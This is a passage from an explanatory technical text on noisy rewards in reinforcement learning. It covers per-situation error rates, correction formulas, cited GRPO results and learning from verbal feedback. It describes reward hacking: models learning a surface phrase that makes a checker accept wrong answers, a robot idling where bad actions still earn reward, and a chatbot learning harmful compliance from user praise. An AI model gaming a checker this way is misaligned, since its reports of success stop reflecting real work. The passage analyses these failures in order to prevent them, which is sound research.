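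### When the rates differ between situations

A single pair of rates can be right on average and wrong everywhere. Suppose the robot spends half its time in a quiet room, where both error rates are 5%, and half in a noisy one, where ρ+ is 35% and ρ− is 19%. The averages are 20% and 12%, the same as in the audit. The correction based on these averages gives the following average rewards:

| Room | Bad action | Good action |
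|---|---|---|
| Quiet | −0.22 | 1.10 |
| Noisy | +0.22 | 0.90 |

In the noisy room, bad actions still earn a small reward at every step, so a robot with nothing useful to do has a reason to wait there. Estimating a separate error rate for each room would fix this. Differences in error rates between problems affect GRPO less because it compares only answers to the same problem, but it is still affected if the checker's error rates differ among those answers.

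Separate rates for each speaker are harder to obtain. In the earlier example, J was 0.78 for nine speakers and −0.22 for the tenth. Dividing by the average of 0.68 leaves the tenth speaker's rewards reversed. With only 20 audited reactions per speaker, the standard error of the tenth speaker's J is about 0.2, which is too large to show reliably whether J is negative.

Cai and colleagues tested both corrections with error rates that depended on the format of the answer. The checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and it always gave the same verdict on the same answer to a problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.6% with uncorrected rewards, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. But the false positive rate was 20% for every format, so the model could not get more wrong answers accepted by changing format. The test therefore left out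 false positives that a model can learn to trigger, which did the most damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

The corrections do not protect against such false positives. Suppose a checker accepts any answer that begins with a certain phrase. With the audit's rates, an accepted answer earns 1.18 and a rejected one −0.29, so using the phrase remains the best strategy. Any formula that uses only the received reward has the same weakness if it gives a received 1 more than a received 0. The Distributional Reward Critic also uses the situation, but it learns from the same received rewards, so it would learn to reward the phrase. Cai and colleagues recommend combining the correction with a better checker when superficial features of an answer can predict the verdict. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

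### Keeping the words

Another option is to train on the comments directly instead of converting them to numbers. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), which argues against reducing mixed comments to scores, proposes a feedback-conditional policy. The model learns to produce an answer given the question and the comment that answer received. After training, a favourable comment, such as "correct and clearly explained", is added to the user's question, and the model writes the kind of answer that received such comments in the training data. In a further stage, the model writes new answers this way, receives new comments and learns from those.

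A model can also use a comment to revise its answer, then learn to give the revised answer straight away. Liu and colleagues tried something similar, having small models learn from a stronger model's revisions, and got mixed results.

Both approaches avoid errors in converting words to numbers. "Smooth, but too high" doesn't have to become 0, and no scorer can count "top left would have been better" as praise. Designers also don't have to decide how many points "excellent" is worth.

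The words themselves can still be wrong. If the recogniser turns "well done" into "well, don't", the model learns from the wrong comment. Remarks can also still be missed, or arrive late and be matched to the wrong action. Random errors like these slow learning, much as they do with numerical feedback. Suppose the channel records praise after 88% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and the model learns to reproduce exactly the answers that came with recorded praise. Each round of fresh comments then multiplies the odds of a good answer by 0.88/0.20 = 4.4. A model that starts with 20% good answers reaches 52% after one round, 83% after two and 96% after three. The odds grow whenever 1 − ρ− > ρ+, which is equivalent to J > 0.

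Sincere praise for the wrong behaviour also remains a problem. If users write "great job!" when a chatbot complies with a harmful request, a model asked for an answer that earns "great job!" learns to comply. Keeping the wording of the feedback makes such cases easier to find, because a reviewer can read what the user praised, while a log of rewards would show only a 1.
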